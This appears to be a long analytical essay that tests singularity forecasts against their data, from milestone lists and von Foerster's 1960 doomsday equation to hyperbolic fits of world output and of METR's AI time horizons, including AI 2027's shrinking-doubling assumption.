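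Schmidhuber also mentioned another kind of forgetting, in which the space a book gives to everything older than n years is proportional to 1/n. If the oldest event in the book is 6,000 years old, the next ones are 3,000, 2,000, 1,500 and 1,200 years old. The wait until the next event falls from 50% of an event's age to 33%, 25% and then 20%. This share doesn't fall in Modis's list, where it averages about half over the whole range, so this kind of forgetting can't explain the list.

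### A historian in 1525

Schmidhuber imagined a historian in 1525 to show how the same reasoning would have worked in the past. Western printing began around 1444. Europeans reached America 48 years later, in 1492, and the Reformation began 24 years after that, in 1516. If the intervals kept halving, the next great events would come in 1528, 1534 and 1537, and history would converge on 1540.

The choice of dates slightly favors the pattern. With 1450 for the printing press and 1517 for the Reformation, the intervals are 42 and 25 years and the convergence date is 1554, which would still have seemed close to a historian in 1525. Schmidhuber added that such a historian would have had other events to include that seemed important then but that people have mostly forgotten. He thought this might explain why there have always been prophets announcing that the end is near.

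Printing, the European voyages and the Reformation were three separate milestones for a historian living nine years after the last of them. Five centuries later, Schmidhuber's series, which is measured in lifetimes, includes all three in a single step around 1400. A historian in 2500 might well put the transistor, the Web and modern AI in one entry.

### How much choice the compiler has

Even a compiler with a perfect memory has to choose which events to list. Schmidhuber allowed each date an error of about 10% of the time left before 2040. On a logarithmic scale, the window from 0.9 to 1.1 times the right value is ln(1.1/0.9) = 0.20 wide, and a doubling is ln 2 = 0.69 wide. The window therefore covers 29% of each doubling, so an event with a random date misses it 71% of the time.

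If a step has four candidate events, the chance that all four miss is 0.71⁴, or about 25%, so at least one fits about 75% of the time. The last column gives the chance of filling all 11 steps that were already in the past when Schmidhuber published his series.

| Candidate events per step | Chance that at least one fits | Chance of filling all 11 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | about 1 in 800,000 |
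| 2 | 50% | about 1 in 2,300 |
| 4 | 75% | 4% |
| 8 | 94% | 48% |

With one candidate per step, a complete series would be very unlikely, but with eight the chance is close to even. Schmidhuber's entry for the step around 1400 names about eight developments. His earliest entries name only one or two, but archaeologists can't date the first bow and arrow to within thousands of years, which gives a compiler similar freedom to choose a date that fits. The calculation assumes that the candidates' dates are unrelated and spread evenly on the logarithmic scale. Real events bunch together, which makes a match less likely. But Schmidhuber also accepted some events outside the 10% window. With a margin of 15%, a single candidate fits 44% of the time, and at least one of four fits 90% of the time.

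The calculation also counts matches between steps and events but ignores events that match no step. The strict window around 1400 closes in 1464, and the one around 1720 opens in 1688. Columbus, Luther, Copernicus and Galileo all fall in between, and Newton's *Principia* of 1687 misses the second window by a year. A compiler who had to find a step for every major event would struggle with those two centuries. Schmidhuber, who was born in 1963, warned that his wish to see the Omega point might lead him to notice patterns that suited him and overlook others.

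### Cows on the way to the singularity

The biologist PZ Myers objected to the biological half of Kurzweil's first chart. Its milestones include reptiles, mammals, primates, the ape superfamily, the family Hominidae, the genus *Homo* and *Homo sapiens*, each a smaller branch of the tree of life that leads to us. In a passage that *Is the Singularity Near?* (2011) quotes, Myers pointed out that the ancestors of cows went through similar divisions over the same billions of years, and asked, "Were they on course to the Singularity? Are they still?"

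Rough dates support Myers, since the intervals shrink for cows as well. Mammals appeared more than 200 million years ago, even-toed hoofed mammals about 55 million years ago, the cattle family about 20 million years ago and domestic cattle about 10,000 years ago. Each named group lies inside a larger and older one, so a list that traces any living species through smaller and smaller groups ends close to the present.

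Kurzweil could reply that only one of these lineages went on to build computers, and that anyone explaining where technology came from has to follow that one. This is reasonable, but whoever compiles the list knows which branch to follow only because they know the outcome. Twenty million years ago, nobody would have had reason to rank the first apes above the first cattle. Myers's objection therefore weakens the claim that a single law of acceleration runs from the first cells to the computer. It weakens the convergence date much less, because that date depends on the last few milestones, which are all human inventions.

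### Facebook and the greatest events

Modis raised the memory problem himself in his 2012 chapter and kept the passage despite the editor's "vehement objections." Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on his list because it was as important as the internet. He asked whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, and whether people a thousand years from now would know what Facebook was. He wrote that fading memory alone could explain the exponential pattern of his milestones.

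By 2025 he thought the danger was small, because people are likely to remember the greatest events. He added that his forecasts depend mainly on the six milestones from the Renaissance onwards, a period he considered too short for historians to have forgotten any of the most important events.

The first argument deals with forgetting, but not with compilers' tendency to include less important events when they are recent, as Facebook illustrates. Even if all the great old events stay on the list, milestones will still get closer together towards the present if the standard for entry falls. Kurzweil's first chart seems to have this fault. It counts printing and the experimental method as one milestone, though they are more than a century apart, but lists the computer and the personal computer separately, though they came only about three decades apart.

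The second argument measures the period in years, but the memory hypothesis concerns ratios of age. For someone writing in 2025, the Renaissance cluster was 567 years old and the AI milestone was two years old, so their ages differ by about eight doublings. The ages of the first use of fire and the Renaissance differ by only about ten. Uneven memory could therefore affect Modis's six milestones almost as much as it could affect those of the 700,000 years before them.

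### Huebner's count of innovations

A much longer list, of 7,198 events since the mid-fifteenth century, gave a different result. Huebner (2005), in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, took the events from a reference book on the history of science and technology. He divided the yearly number of events by the world's population and fitted a modified bell curve, which peaked in 1873. He projected that by 2024 the rate would fall below three events a year per billion people, the highest rate of the Dark Ages. He checked this against US patents and found that the number granted to residents per head of population had peaked in 1916, with a noticeable recovery in the 1990s. He estimated that technology had already reached 85% of its economic limit. However, he allowed that the limit might lie in the human brain and that artificial intelligence might help people past it.

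The decline comes from dividing by population, and Huebner acknowledged that the twentieth century had more innovations than the nineteenth. On his fitted curve, the rate peaked in 1873 at about 16 events a year per billion people. *Entering a dark age of innovation* (Adler, 2005) gives the current rate as seven. Multiplying each rate by the population at the time shows that the total rose from a little over 20 events a year to about 45. Even the "Dark Ages" rate of three per billion would produce about 24 events a year in a world of eight billion people, slightly more than in 1873.

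Forecasts that milestones will converge concern the total rate of milestones, so a fall in the rate per head doesn't refute them. But Huebner's total only doubled between 1873 and 2005, whereas Korotayev's formula, with a convergence date of 2029, gives a 6.5-fold rise.

Memory can't explain the decline Huebner found, because a bias towards recent events would have hidden it. The reference book shows signs of that bias, with 37 entries about space shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003. Huebner noted that the decline would be steeper if he removed such minor improvements. But the editors' selection of entries may have contributed to the decline, because a book has a limited number of pages and they can't add entries as fast as the number of scientists and engineers grows.

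Adler collected several replies. Kurzweil called the list arbitrary and said that its roughly 7,000 events had no basis as a measure of innovation. The same objection could be made to the lists from reference works that he used to defend his own charts. John Smart, of the Acceleration Studies Foundation, accepted the count but thought that it missed most of the innovation now going on inside computers, such as the automated design behind a modern car. Huebner answered that if the people who chronicle technology don't notice a development, it is probably minor. This assumes that chroniclers notice the important developments, which is what Smart doubted.

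In *Discussion of Huebner Article*, Modis (2005) argued that the people who produce innovations are a shrinking share of the world's population. If so, the number of innovations per person could fall even if each innovator were as productive as ever. Huebner had foreseen this objection, and it was one reason for the patent check, which leaves out poor countries with fast-growing populations.

### Independent lists, and tests that could settle the matter

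Kurzweil's main answer to the charge of selection is that the acceleration "does not depend on my particular selection of events", because fifteen different lists show it. This responds well to the suspicion that he chose events to fit a line, but does little to address the memory hypothesis. Kurzweil's historians are all contemporaries, as Schmidhuber pointed out, so any tendency to remember recent events in more detail would affect all their lists. Two of the fifteen lists are also Modis's own.

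The defenders have a stronger case about the distant past. Fossil evidence suggests that there were no animals two billion years ago, so their absence from the lists is not due to compilers forgetting them. Some of the acceleration between the first cells and the first tools is therefore probably real, but this doesn't help to predict when it will end.

Lists compiled in other centuries would be a fairer test than a modern list cut off at 1800, because the modern compiler has already left out many eighteenth-century milestones. If the pattern comes from compilers' memories, each list should converge near the date it was compiled, so a list from 1700 would converge near 1700 and one from 1900 near 1900. If the pattern comes from history, lists from every century should converge on roughly the same date.

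Schmidhuber's historian was imaginary, but old lists do exist. The French philosopher Condorcet, writing in 1793 and 1794, divided history into epochs. Three successive epochs ended with the invention of printing, Descartes and the French Republic. If we date these to 1450, 1637 and 1792, the intervals are 187 and 155 years and converge around 2543. That is about 750 years after Condorcet wrote, which counts slightly against the memory hypothesis, but it is also about 500 years later than 2040. Three dates from a single list aren't enough to settle the question, but a few dozen chronologies from different centuries might be.

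Successive editions of one encyclopaedia could also show how fast events drop out. Suppose an edition from 1910 lists twenty major events for the previous fifty years, and a modern edition with the same rules for inclusion keeps only five of them. A forecaster could then expect about three-quarters of today's recent milestones to disappear within a century, and correct the list before fitting a curve to it.

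Another remedy is to fix the criteria before looking at any dates. A forecaster could count every technology that a quarter of the people in rich countries came to use, whether or not historians considered it important. That would stop the standard from being lower for more recent technologies, but it favours consumer products and can't be applied as far back as the invention of writing.

Eric Drexler, known for early work on nanotechnology, proposed in his reply to Huebner that researchers should track capabilities directly, such as the speed of transport, the capacity of data channels and the cost of computation. Each tenfold improvement could then count as a milestone, so the list would not depend on which events its compiler remembered. Drexler noted that some of these capabilities have followed exponential trends and others have not. Milestones defined this way would converge only if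 growth were faster than exponential.

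## Growth curves that reach infinity: population and economic output

World population and world output have the longest records of any quantities to which forecasters fit growth curves, and both grew faster than exponentially for long periods. The best-known forecast based on them gave the date Friday 13 November 2026, which has now passed.

### The doomsday equation

*Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, *Science*, 1960) begins with the usual equation for population growth, dN/dt = aN, where N is the number of people and a is births minus deaths per person per year. If a is constant, growth is exponential. In most species, crowding lowers a, which gives a logistic curve.

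They assumed the opposite for humans. People can communicate and form coalitions, and a large enough coalition faces nature like one player in a two-player game. A bigger population should then be better at overcoming hazards, so a should rise with N:

a = a₀N^(1/k)

Putting this into the first equation gives dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k), and the solution is

N = K/τ^k

where τ is the number of years left before a date t₀, and K = (k/a₀)^k. If k is 1, this is an ordinary hyperbola. The population reaches infinity when τ reaches zero, and the article named that date "doomsday".

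To test the idea, von Foerster and his colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, leaving out any that seemed to be copied from another. A least-squares fit gave t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years, k = 0.990 ± 0.009 and K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%.

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" argued that its date was fairly safe because it lay only 4% beyond the end of the data. That is true in calendar years, but the extrapolation was much larger when measured in population growth. On the paper's curve, the population doubled about five times between AD 1 and 1960 and had to double another six times by the start of 2026.

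They also calculated how accurately earlier rulers could have forecast the date from the population figures of their own time. Charlemagne would have been within 300 years, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30, while a forecaster in 1960 could get within about 10. The errors shrink mainly because the date gets closer, and each is between about an eighth and a quarter of the time left.

The article gives the wrong factor for the time the population takes to double. By its own equation, the doubling time is (1 − 2^(−1/k))τ, which is 0.503τ when k = 0.990, but the article prints 0.445τ. The curve gives a population of 2.79 billion in 1960 and twice that in 1993, nearly 34 years later, whereas the printed factor gives a doubling time of just under 30 years. The error does not affect the date or the population forecasts, but Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov.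 13, 2026*, gives doubling times of about 30 years for 1960 and five for 2016, which fit the printed factor better than the correct one.

### The joke and the proposal behind it

The fitted date of 2026.87 falls in mid-November, but the error of five and a half years either way is too large to identify a specific day. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist, told Gibbs (*Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, 2026) that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and the choice of day was a joke.

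Von Foerster had trained as a magician before he became a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. The historian Alan MacEachern, who went through von Foerster's papers, reports in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (2026) that people "choke" to death on doomsday in a draft, but in the published article "They will be squeezed to death." When *Science* sent von Foerster a reply that it planned to print, he took it seriously and wrote a withering answer. He had to revise the answer in a hurry when he learned that the reply, like his own deadpan article, was a joke.

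The article seriously proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the population steady as a thermostat holds a temperature. Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that this meant roughly halving the birth rate, to a little over two children per family. The methods they listed included legislation and heavy taxes on larger families. They did not say which they favoured, and MacEachern points out that population control at the time could mean either better access to contraception or coercion. A woman in Nova Scotia wrote to von Foerster that the problem would soon be solved if women could have only the children they wanted, and he replied that he agreed wholeheartedly.

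As the date approached, *Science* published a retrospective by the economist Javier Birchenall, *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark*. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, complains that Birchenall treats von Foerster's article too much as a failed prediction. Rocha, who had discussed the article with von Foerster, says it was meant to show that a fixed model of the past is hopeless for a system that can change its own behaviour, and that people should act before the planet's limits forced a change. This is a fair account of the motive, but the article also made a testable claim that its curve was a good description of two thousand years of data.

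### How the forecast did

The table compares the 1960 equation with estimates from the United Nations.

| Year | Equation (billions) | UN estimate (billions) | Error of the equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 | 7% too low |
| 1970 | 3.28 | 3.69 | 11% too low |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.45 | 11% too low |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 | 6% too low |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.17 | 12% too high |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.02 | 55% too high |
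| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.89 | 237% too high |

For three decades the real population was larger than the doomsday equation predicted. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists the follow-up articles, including his own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (*Science*, 1987). Population fell below the predicted level in the mid-1990s. Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026) likewise dates the equation's failure to about 1993.

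The trend had broken long before that. Under the equation, the growth rate would have passed 2.1% a year in 1980 and kept rising, to more than 14% by 2020. The actual rate peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since halved, according to Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). The population continued to match the forecast for another quarter of a century because it had started ahead of the forecast and because a total responds slowly to a change in its growth rate. The growth rate is therefore a better test than the total of whether a hyperbolic trend is continuing.

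The rate fell because people had fewer children. Women had five children on average in 1960 and have 2.2 now, and yearly births fell from 32 to 16 per thousand people (Hart, 2026, *News just in*). This drop in the birth rate is almost exactly the cut von Foerster and his colleagues had asked for. Fernández-Villaverde (2026), in *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It*, finds the recent decline concentrated in low- and middle-income countries and attributes it to modern life, which makes it easy to have no children and expensive to have a third. The equation had no term for such choices. It rested on the assumption that whatever made people safer and richer would also make them multiply faster.

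Hart's dates for successive doublings of the population show the break in the trend. The population took more than 300 years to go from half a billion to one billion in 1805, then 121 years to reach two billion in 1926, and 48 years to reach four billion in 1974. The last interval was about 0.4 times as long as the one before it. A forecaster in 1974 who assumed that this ratio would hold would have put the convergence date at about 2006 and expected the next doubling to take 19 years. It took 48 years, the same as the previous doubling.

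Researchers have since repaired the curve in different ways, and their dates differ widely:

- Yakovenko (2025), in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, finds hyperbolic growth only from about 1700, heading for a singularity in 2030. Because the data have left that curve, he bends it into a population peak in the same year. Hart cites projections that put the peak near the end of the century, at 10.3 billion.
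- Zaccone and Trachenko (2025), in *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by the most general dynamic model*, let the growth rate vary as e^(KN), where a positive K produces an explosion and a negative K a slowdown. With the K that fits the years before the 1970s, infinity arrives as early as 2053. But K turned negative around 1970.

The second model covers 12,000 years of data by changing K whenever the trend changes. It describes the change in 1970 but doesn't explain why a forecaster in 1960 should have expected it.

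### Why more people might mean faster progress

A population curve is evidence about technology only if the two are linked. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, linked them by combining two ideas, as Collins (2013) explains in *Population, technological progress and the evolution of innovative potential*. The first is that more people have more ideas, and an idea is just as useful however many people share it. The second is that technology limited population for most of history, because whenever people learned to produce more food, their numbers rose until the extra was gone.

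Let A be the level of technology and suppose that each person adds to its growth rate, so that A grows at a rate gN. If the land supports a population proportional to A, then N must grow at the same rate as A:

dN/dt = gN × N = gN²

This is the doomsday equation with k = 1. Von Foerster and his colleagues had assumed that a larger population helps growth. Kremer gave a mechanism for this, which implies that technology accelerates along with population.

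Kremer tested the idea in two ways. The first was to check whether population's growth rate had been proportional to its size over the long record, and DeLong (1998) reports that on Kremer's figures this was roughly true until 1950. The second was to compare places that rising seas had cut off from each other at the end of the last ice age. The largest, Europe, Asia and Africa together, should have advanced fastest, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, and they ranked in that order when Europeans reached the others. The second test is more persuasive because it doesn't depend on guessing the world's population in 5000 BC, but it has only a handful of cases, and they differed in climate, crops and animals as well as in size.

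Newer data weaken the first test. TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026), an article prompted by Birchenall's retrospective, reports that the association between population size and growth gets weaker when the figures run to 2023. The added years are a tiny part of the timeline, but they strongly influence the result because they contain the largest populations ever. The newer data are a bigger problem for the curve than for Kremer's theory that more people produce more ideas, since that can still be true after richer people stop having more children.

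### Curves fitted to world output

Johansen and Sornette fitted singularities to both population and economic data and got the same date for each, 2052 ± 10 years. They attributed the match to feedback between population, capital and technology, which can reach infinity together even if none of them would alone. They expected actual growth to stay finite, and thought that humanity might already have entered the transition.

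A fitted curve of this kind treats wars, plagues and luck only as errors. David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built chance into the model in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). He treated the history of gross world product, the total output of the world economy, as one of many paths a random process could have taken. The size of the economy sets the average growth rate, and shocks push the path up or down. He estimated the process from data going back to 10,000 BC and ran it forward many times from 2019, which gives a range of dates instead of one.

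Output reached infinity in practically every run of Roodman's model, and the median year was 2047. Roodman (2026), a new version of the paper, keeps that median, though Roodman considers the range of credible future paths wide. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* restates the forecast as a growth rate, with a 50% chance that the world economy will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2043. At that rate it would double in under three years, compared with 23 years at the 3% growth that standard forecasts assume.

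Most historical observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions from earlier observations. The model fits recent decades less well, because growth was steady when the model predicted it would rise. Roodman doesn't believe output can become infinite. When he adds natural resources that the economy can use up, the model no longer reaches infinity, and an explosion can turn into a collapse. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly smooth growth in rich countries suggest, which is a weaker claim than predicting a date and easier to defend.

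### What the ancient figures can support

Fitting a curve from 10,000 BC onward requires figures that go back that far. The table uses the population series that DeLong took from Kremer. If growth were exactly proportional to population, the last column would be constant.

| Period | Population (millions) | Growth per year | Growth per 100 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–1000 BC | 4 to 50 | 0.03% | 0.20% |
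| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 50 to 170 | 0.12% | 0.13% |
| AD 1–1000 | 170 to 265 | 0.04% | 0.02% |
| 1000–1500 | 265 to 425 | 0.09% | 0.03% |
| 1500–1750 | 425 to 720 | 0.21% | 0.04% |
| 1750–1850 | 720 to 1,200 | 0.51% | 0.05% |
| 1850–1900 | 1,200 to 1,800 | 0.81% | 0.06% |
| 1900–1950 | 1,800 to 2,500 | 0.66% | 0.03% |

After AD 1 the last column stays within a factor of three while the population grows about fifteenfold, so the rule has some support in that period. It fails badly before then, because population grew almost three times as fast in the thousand years before AD 1 as in the thousand years after, even though the earlier population was far smaller. The doomsday equation gives only 95 million people in AD 1, a little over half of Kremer's figure and about a third of the 300 million that Johansen and Sornette cite.

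Nobody counted early populations, so estimates rest on scraps of archaeology and on assumptions about how many people a given way of farming could feed. The figures for output are even less reliable, and they aren't independent of the population figures. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) traces their sources. DeLong's series, which goes back a million years, combines Kremer's population estimates with incomes that the economic historian Angus Maddison worked out for the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. For the years before 1500, Maddison relied heavily on a 1978 atlas of population history. A hyperbola in ancient output therefore largely reflects the hyperbola in population, so the two can't be used to confirm each other.

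Ben Garfinkel reviewed this evidence in a 2020 paper, *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, and found very little support for a long hyperbolic trend. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC all go back to one speculative paragraph in an older book. The better-grounded archaeological data, such as counts of dated remains, fitted the hyperbola poorly if at all. Garfinkel accepted that growth sped up enormously in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. But a single jump would explain that just as well as a trend running since the first farmers would, and would not imply a convergence date.

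Garfinkel's argument mostly supports uncertainty about whether growth was hyperbolic, since bad data can't rule out a hyperbola either. It weakens Roodman's 2047 date more than Kremer's mechanism, because the date depends on a precise estimate of how growth has varied with size over twelve thousand years, and the figures for most of that time are close to guesses.

### A staircase in place of a curve

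In a 2000 paper, *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson had already fitted world output with separate periods of exponential growth, each much faster than the last. Hanson later gave rounded doubling times for the economy of about 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, 900 years under farming and 15 years under industry. Growth was thus about 280 times faster under farming than under hunting and gathering, and 60 times faster under industry than under farming.

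Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Hanson thought the pattern "weakly" suggested that a new mode might appear within a century. Each mode had multiplied output by a few hundred, or about eight doublings, before the next took over. Eight doublings took 7,200 years under farming but take only 120 under industry.

On this view growth never becomes infinite. Growth within each mode is steady, so past data contain no sign that a jump is near. A forecaster in 1700 who studied a thousand years of farming would have found no sign of the next jump. However, two jumps are too few to show how large a third would be or when to expect it, and the size of the first depends on the same ancient figures that Garfinkel distrusts.

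Economic growth has been steady since about 1970, as expected in the middle of a step if growth follows a staircase. If it follows a smooth hyperbola, the growth rate should have kept rising, so the steadiness needs explaining.

### Whether AI could restart the loop

Kremer's mechanism could explain that failure. More people produced more ideas, more ideas produced more food, and more food produced more people. The last step stopped working when richer families began to have fewer children. Machines replaced much physical labor but didn't come up with ideas, so economies could no longer turn extra output into extra inventors at the old rate.

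*Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* discusses growth models that include this break, after which extra output no longer led to extra people. These models correctly imply that growth needn't have risen since 1880, and that it would accelerate again if extra output once more led to extra people. AI could take the place of those people. If a company can spend its profits on computers that do research, it can add researchers within months, whereas a growing population took a generation to supply them. Roodman regards AI as the most plausible route to a new growth explosion.

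Whether the loop accelerates depends on how fast ideas get harder to find. Suppose output rises in proportion to technology, A, the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to output, and the work needed for each percentage point of progress rises as A^β. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(1−β). If β is 0.5, a hundredfold advance in technology makes growth ten times faster. If β is 1, growth stays constant even as the number of AI researchers rises, and if β is 1.5, the same advance cuts growth to a tenth. The calculation also assumes that AI systems can do all research, including experiments that take a fixed time.

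Even if the loop restarted, the forecast dates of 2026 and 2047 would not apply, because they come from a trend in which people did the thinking. A new trend would start when AI systems could replace researchers on a large scale. Its speed would depend on the cost of computing and on β, and no one can estimate either from ancient population figures.

### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus avoided the problems with ancient data by searching modern statistics for signs of an approaching explosion in growth. His paper, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, first appeared in 2015 and was published in a journal in 2021. In it, he asks what an economy would look like if computing were about to drive growth upwards without limit.

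Whether growth accelerates depends on how people spend their money. Suppose productivity rises by 20% a year in computing and by 1% everywhere else. If computing is 5% of the economy, overall productivity rises by about 2% a year, and if it is half, by 10.5%. So growth accelerates only if computing's share keeps rising. But computing keeps getting cheaper, which lowers its share unless people buy so much more of it that their total spending on it rises. Lighting, for example, costs a tiny fraction of what it did in 1800, and people use far more of it, but it is still a minor part of their spending.

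Nordhaus found no sign that spending was moving towards the goods whose prices fell fastest. On the production side, if machines were taking over from workers, productivity growth should have been speeding up and capital per unit of output should have been rising, but neither was happening. Capital owners' share of national income and information technology's share of the capital stock were both rising, as explosive growth requires, but at the pace of recent years they would have taken about a century to reach the necessary levels.

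He concluded that the singularity was not near. The data end before companies began using AI systems for much of their programming and research, so they can't show how the economy responds to them. The tests could also take years to detect a change in the underlying process, as with population after 1968, and a first sharp rise in AI research might barely register in national income. But the tests have an advantage over every curve in this field, because statistical offices publish the figures each year and anyone can check whether capital's share and productivity growth have started to climb.

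## Hyperbolic and superexponential fits to AI progress

Forecasters have fitted similar curves to measurements of AI. These data are far more reliable than guesses about the population in 5000 BC, but they cover only a few years, and many accelerating curves look alike over such a short period.

Most of these fits use the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit research group that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it as the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mainly in programming and machine learning, and then gives the same tasks to AI systems. The systems succeed less often on longer tasks, and the time horizon is the task length at which their fitted success rate falls to 50%. In August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 had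 a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. The longest time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

### A hyperbola fitted to time horizons

In 2025 a contributor to the online forum LessWrong fitted METR's figures with the curve

H = C/(T − t)^q

Here H is the time horizon, T is the date at which it becomes infinite, C sets the scale, and q is a power that the forecaster chooses. With q = 1 the curve is an ordinary hyperbola, much like the 1960 population equation. A larger q gives a later date:

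| q | Date of infinite time horizon | Time from month-long tasks to infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 November 2025 | 1 day |
| 2 | 6 May 2026 | 1 month |
| 3 | 15 November 2026 | 3.6 months |
| 4 | 29 May 2027 | 7.4 months |
| 5 | 11 December 2027 | 11.9 months |

The author thought that q was at most 3, because such powers are usually close to 1 in physics and because an AI system that could do month-long tasks should need only a few more months to manage tasks of any length. The author reported that even with q = 1, the squared error was a third of that of an exponential.

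Another contributor read the code and found that the author had fitted the hyperbola to the time horizons themselves but the exponential to their logarithms. On a logarithmic scale, predicting two minutes when the true value is one minute is as large an error as predicting two hours when the true value is one hour. On an ordinary scale, the second error is 60 times as large, or 3,600 times after squaring. An exponential fitted to logarithms can therefore have large errors on the longest time horizons, and the author had compared the two curves on the ordinary scale, where those errors dominate.

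In the original comparison, the exponential's error was 1.29, against 0.209 for the hyperbola with q = 2. When the critic fitted both on the ordinary scale, the exponential's error fell to 0.107, about half the hyperbola's. The exponential also fit better when both were fitted to logarithms. The author accepted the correction and put a notice at the top of the post. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential also fits models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola does.

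The dates in the table also suggest an exponential. As q grows and T moves further away, the curve approaches an exponential, just as (1 + x/n)^n approaches e^x. If the true curve is an exponential with growth rate k, each increase of 1 in q should eventually delay T by 1/k years. In the corrected fit, k is 1.84 per year, so the delay should be 198 days. The steps between the dates in the table are 181, 193, 195 and 196 days. The author had noticed that the error kept falling until q reached about 40, which would put the date around 2047.

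All three of the author's preferred dates have passed. METR measured a time horizon of about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which was released a few weeks after the first date. The author had claimed only that AI systems with an infinite time horizon would be able to do any task a professional software engineer can do, not that this would be a technological singularity.

The exponential's better fit isn't enough to predict what happens next. The critic also tried a double exponential, which fitted about as well and predicted much faster growth, and an S-curve, which had a lower error and predicted much slower growth.

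### Why a straight line sends the date to infinity

In February 2026 Cam Pedersen calculated a date to the millisecond, on 18 July 2034, in a half-joking essay called *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*. It used five series:

- scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models
- the amount of text that a dollar buys from a model
- the intervals between major model releases
- the number of AI papers about "emergent" behaviour, meaning abilities that appear unexpectedly as models grow
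- the share of code that the AI assistant Copilot writes

Pedersen fitted each series with k/(T − t) + c and looked for the T that gave the smallest error. Only the count of papers had one. For the other four series, the fit kept improving as T moved later.

The algebra explains why. Let s be the number of years since a series began, and D the number of years from its beginning to T. Then

k/(D − s) = (k/D)(1 + s/D + s²/D² + …)

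The first term is a constant and the second is a straight line. The later terms produce all the curvature, and they become negligible beside the straight line when D is large. At the midpoint of five years of data, a hyperbola with D = 10 lies below the straight line between its end points by 17% of the total rise. The gap is 1.3% with D = 100 and 0.1% with D = 1,000. If noisy points lie along a straight line, a fitting program will therefore keep moving the date later until it reaches the edge of its search range. A forecaster who doesn't check for this will report that edge as the predicted date.

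Pedersen checked whether each series had a best-fit date of its own and ignored those that didn't. The resulting date therefore depended entirely on the papers. Removing them moved the date to the edge of the search range, while removing any other series had no effect. When a reader pointed out three wrong exam scores, Pedersen corrected them and got the same date, to the millisecond.

Pedersen concluded that machines improve at a constant rate while human excitement about them accelerates. The claim about excitement is reasonable, though researchers can lose interest in a topic before 2034. But the fits don't show that machines improve at a constant rate. Exam scores and shares of code cannot exceed 100%, so they can't follow a curve to infinity however fast AI improves. Pedersen took logarithms of the amount of text per dollar, which turns exponential growth into a straight line. The Copilot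 series had only two points, and any curve with two adjustable constants can pass through both.

### The shrinking doublings of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent in 2027. One of the forecasting methods behind it extended METR's trend to the time horizon of a "superhuman coder". One of the two main forecasters put that threshold at 1.5 months of human work, and the other put it at ten years. Each gave a probability of about 40% to exponential growth and about 40% to superexponential growth in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

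Suppose the first doubling takes 4 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so the second takes 3.6 months and the third takes 3.24. By the formula for shrinking intervals, infinitely many doublings fit into 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months. The table starts from 15 minutes, as the AI 2027 model did, and treats a work year as 2,000 hours.

| Doublings | Time horizon | Months if each doubling is 10% shorter | Months if all take 4 months |
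|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 minutes | 4.0 | 4 |
| 5 | 8 hours | 16.4 | 20 |
| 10 | 6 working weeks | 26.1 | 40 |
| 20 | 131 working years | 35.1 | 80 |
| 30 | 134,000 working years | 38.3 | 120 |
| Infinitely many | Infinite | 40.0 | Never |

This is the LessWrong curve with a different power. The time left shrinks by 10% with each doubling of the time horizon, and 0.9 raised to the power 6.6 is about 1/2, so the power q is about 6.6.

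A computational physicist explained in a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum that the threshold hardly matters because the curve reaches infinity on a fixed date. In the worked example, raising the threshold from 1.5 months to ten years adds about 7 months to the forecast, compared with 25 months if doublings were constant. The starting point also has little effect on the most likely arrival date. When someone changed it in the model's code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, that date was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

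The 10% figure does matter. The worked case reaches infinity after 80 months if each doubling is 5% shorter than the last, and after 27 months if each is 15% shorter. The first version of the model set the figure at 10% with no uncertainty, but the caption of a chart the team circulated used 15%.

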